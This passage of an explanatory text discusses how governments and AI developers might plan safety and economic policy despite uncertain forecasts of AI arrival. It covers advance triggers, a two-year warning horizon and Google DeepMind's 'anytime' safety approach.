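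They recommend starting with measures that would be useful at any date, such as training officials to evaluate AI systems and tracking what the systems can do. For the rest, they suggest agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a change of plan, such as an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Different policies need different triggers. A government can wait for signs of unemployment before paying out more support, but it has to build the payment system years earlier. Safety measures should respond to a model's abilities before it is released, since a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use the model.

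Waiting for a trigger works only if it leaves enough time to act. Yudkowsky advises anyone without special knowledge to adopt a general policy that needs no more than two years' warning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a related approach. It concentrates on "anytime" safety methods, which developers can build into present-day systems, and also recommends some investment in research that would take longer to pay off but might provide greater safety. The paper assumes that AI abilities will improve without large sudden jumps, so that preparing for the next generation of systems is usually enough.

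Some preparations take more than two years however well people plan. A ten-year research programme has to start by 2027 to be ready in 2037, and whether to start it depends on the chance that AI will arrive at all and the chance that it will arrive late enough for the results to be useful. Concentrating on the median date would leave out the quick measures needed if AI arrives early and the slow ones that can be finished only if it arrives late, so the wide range of forecast dates is a reason to fund both.
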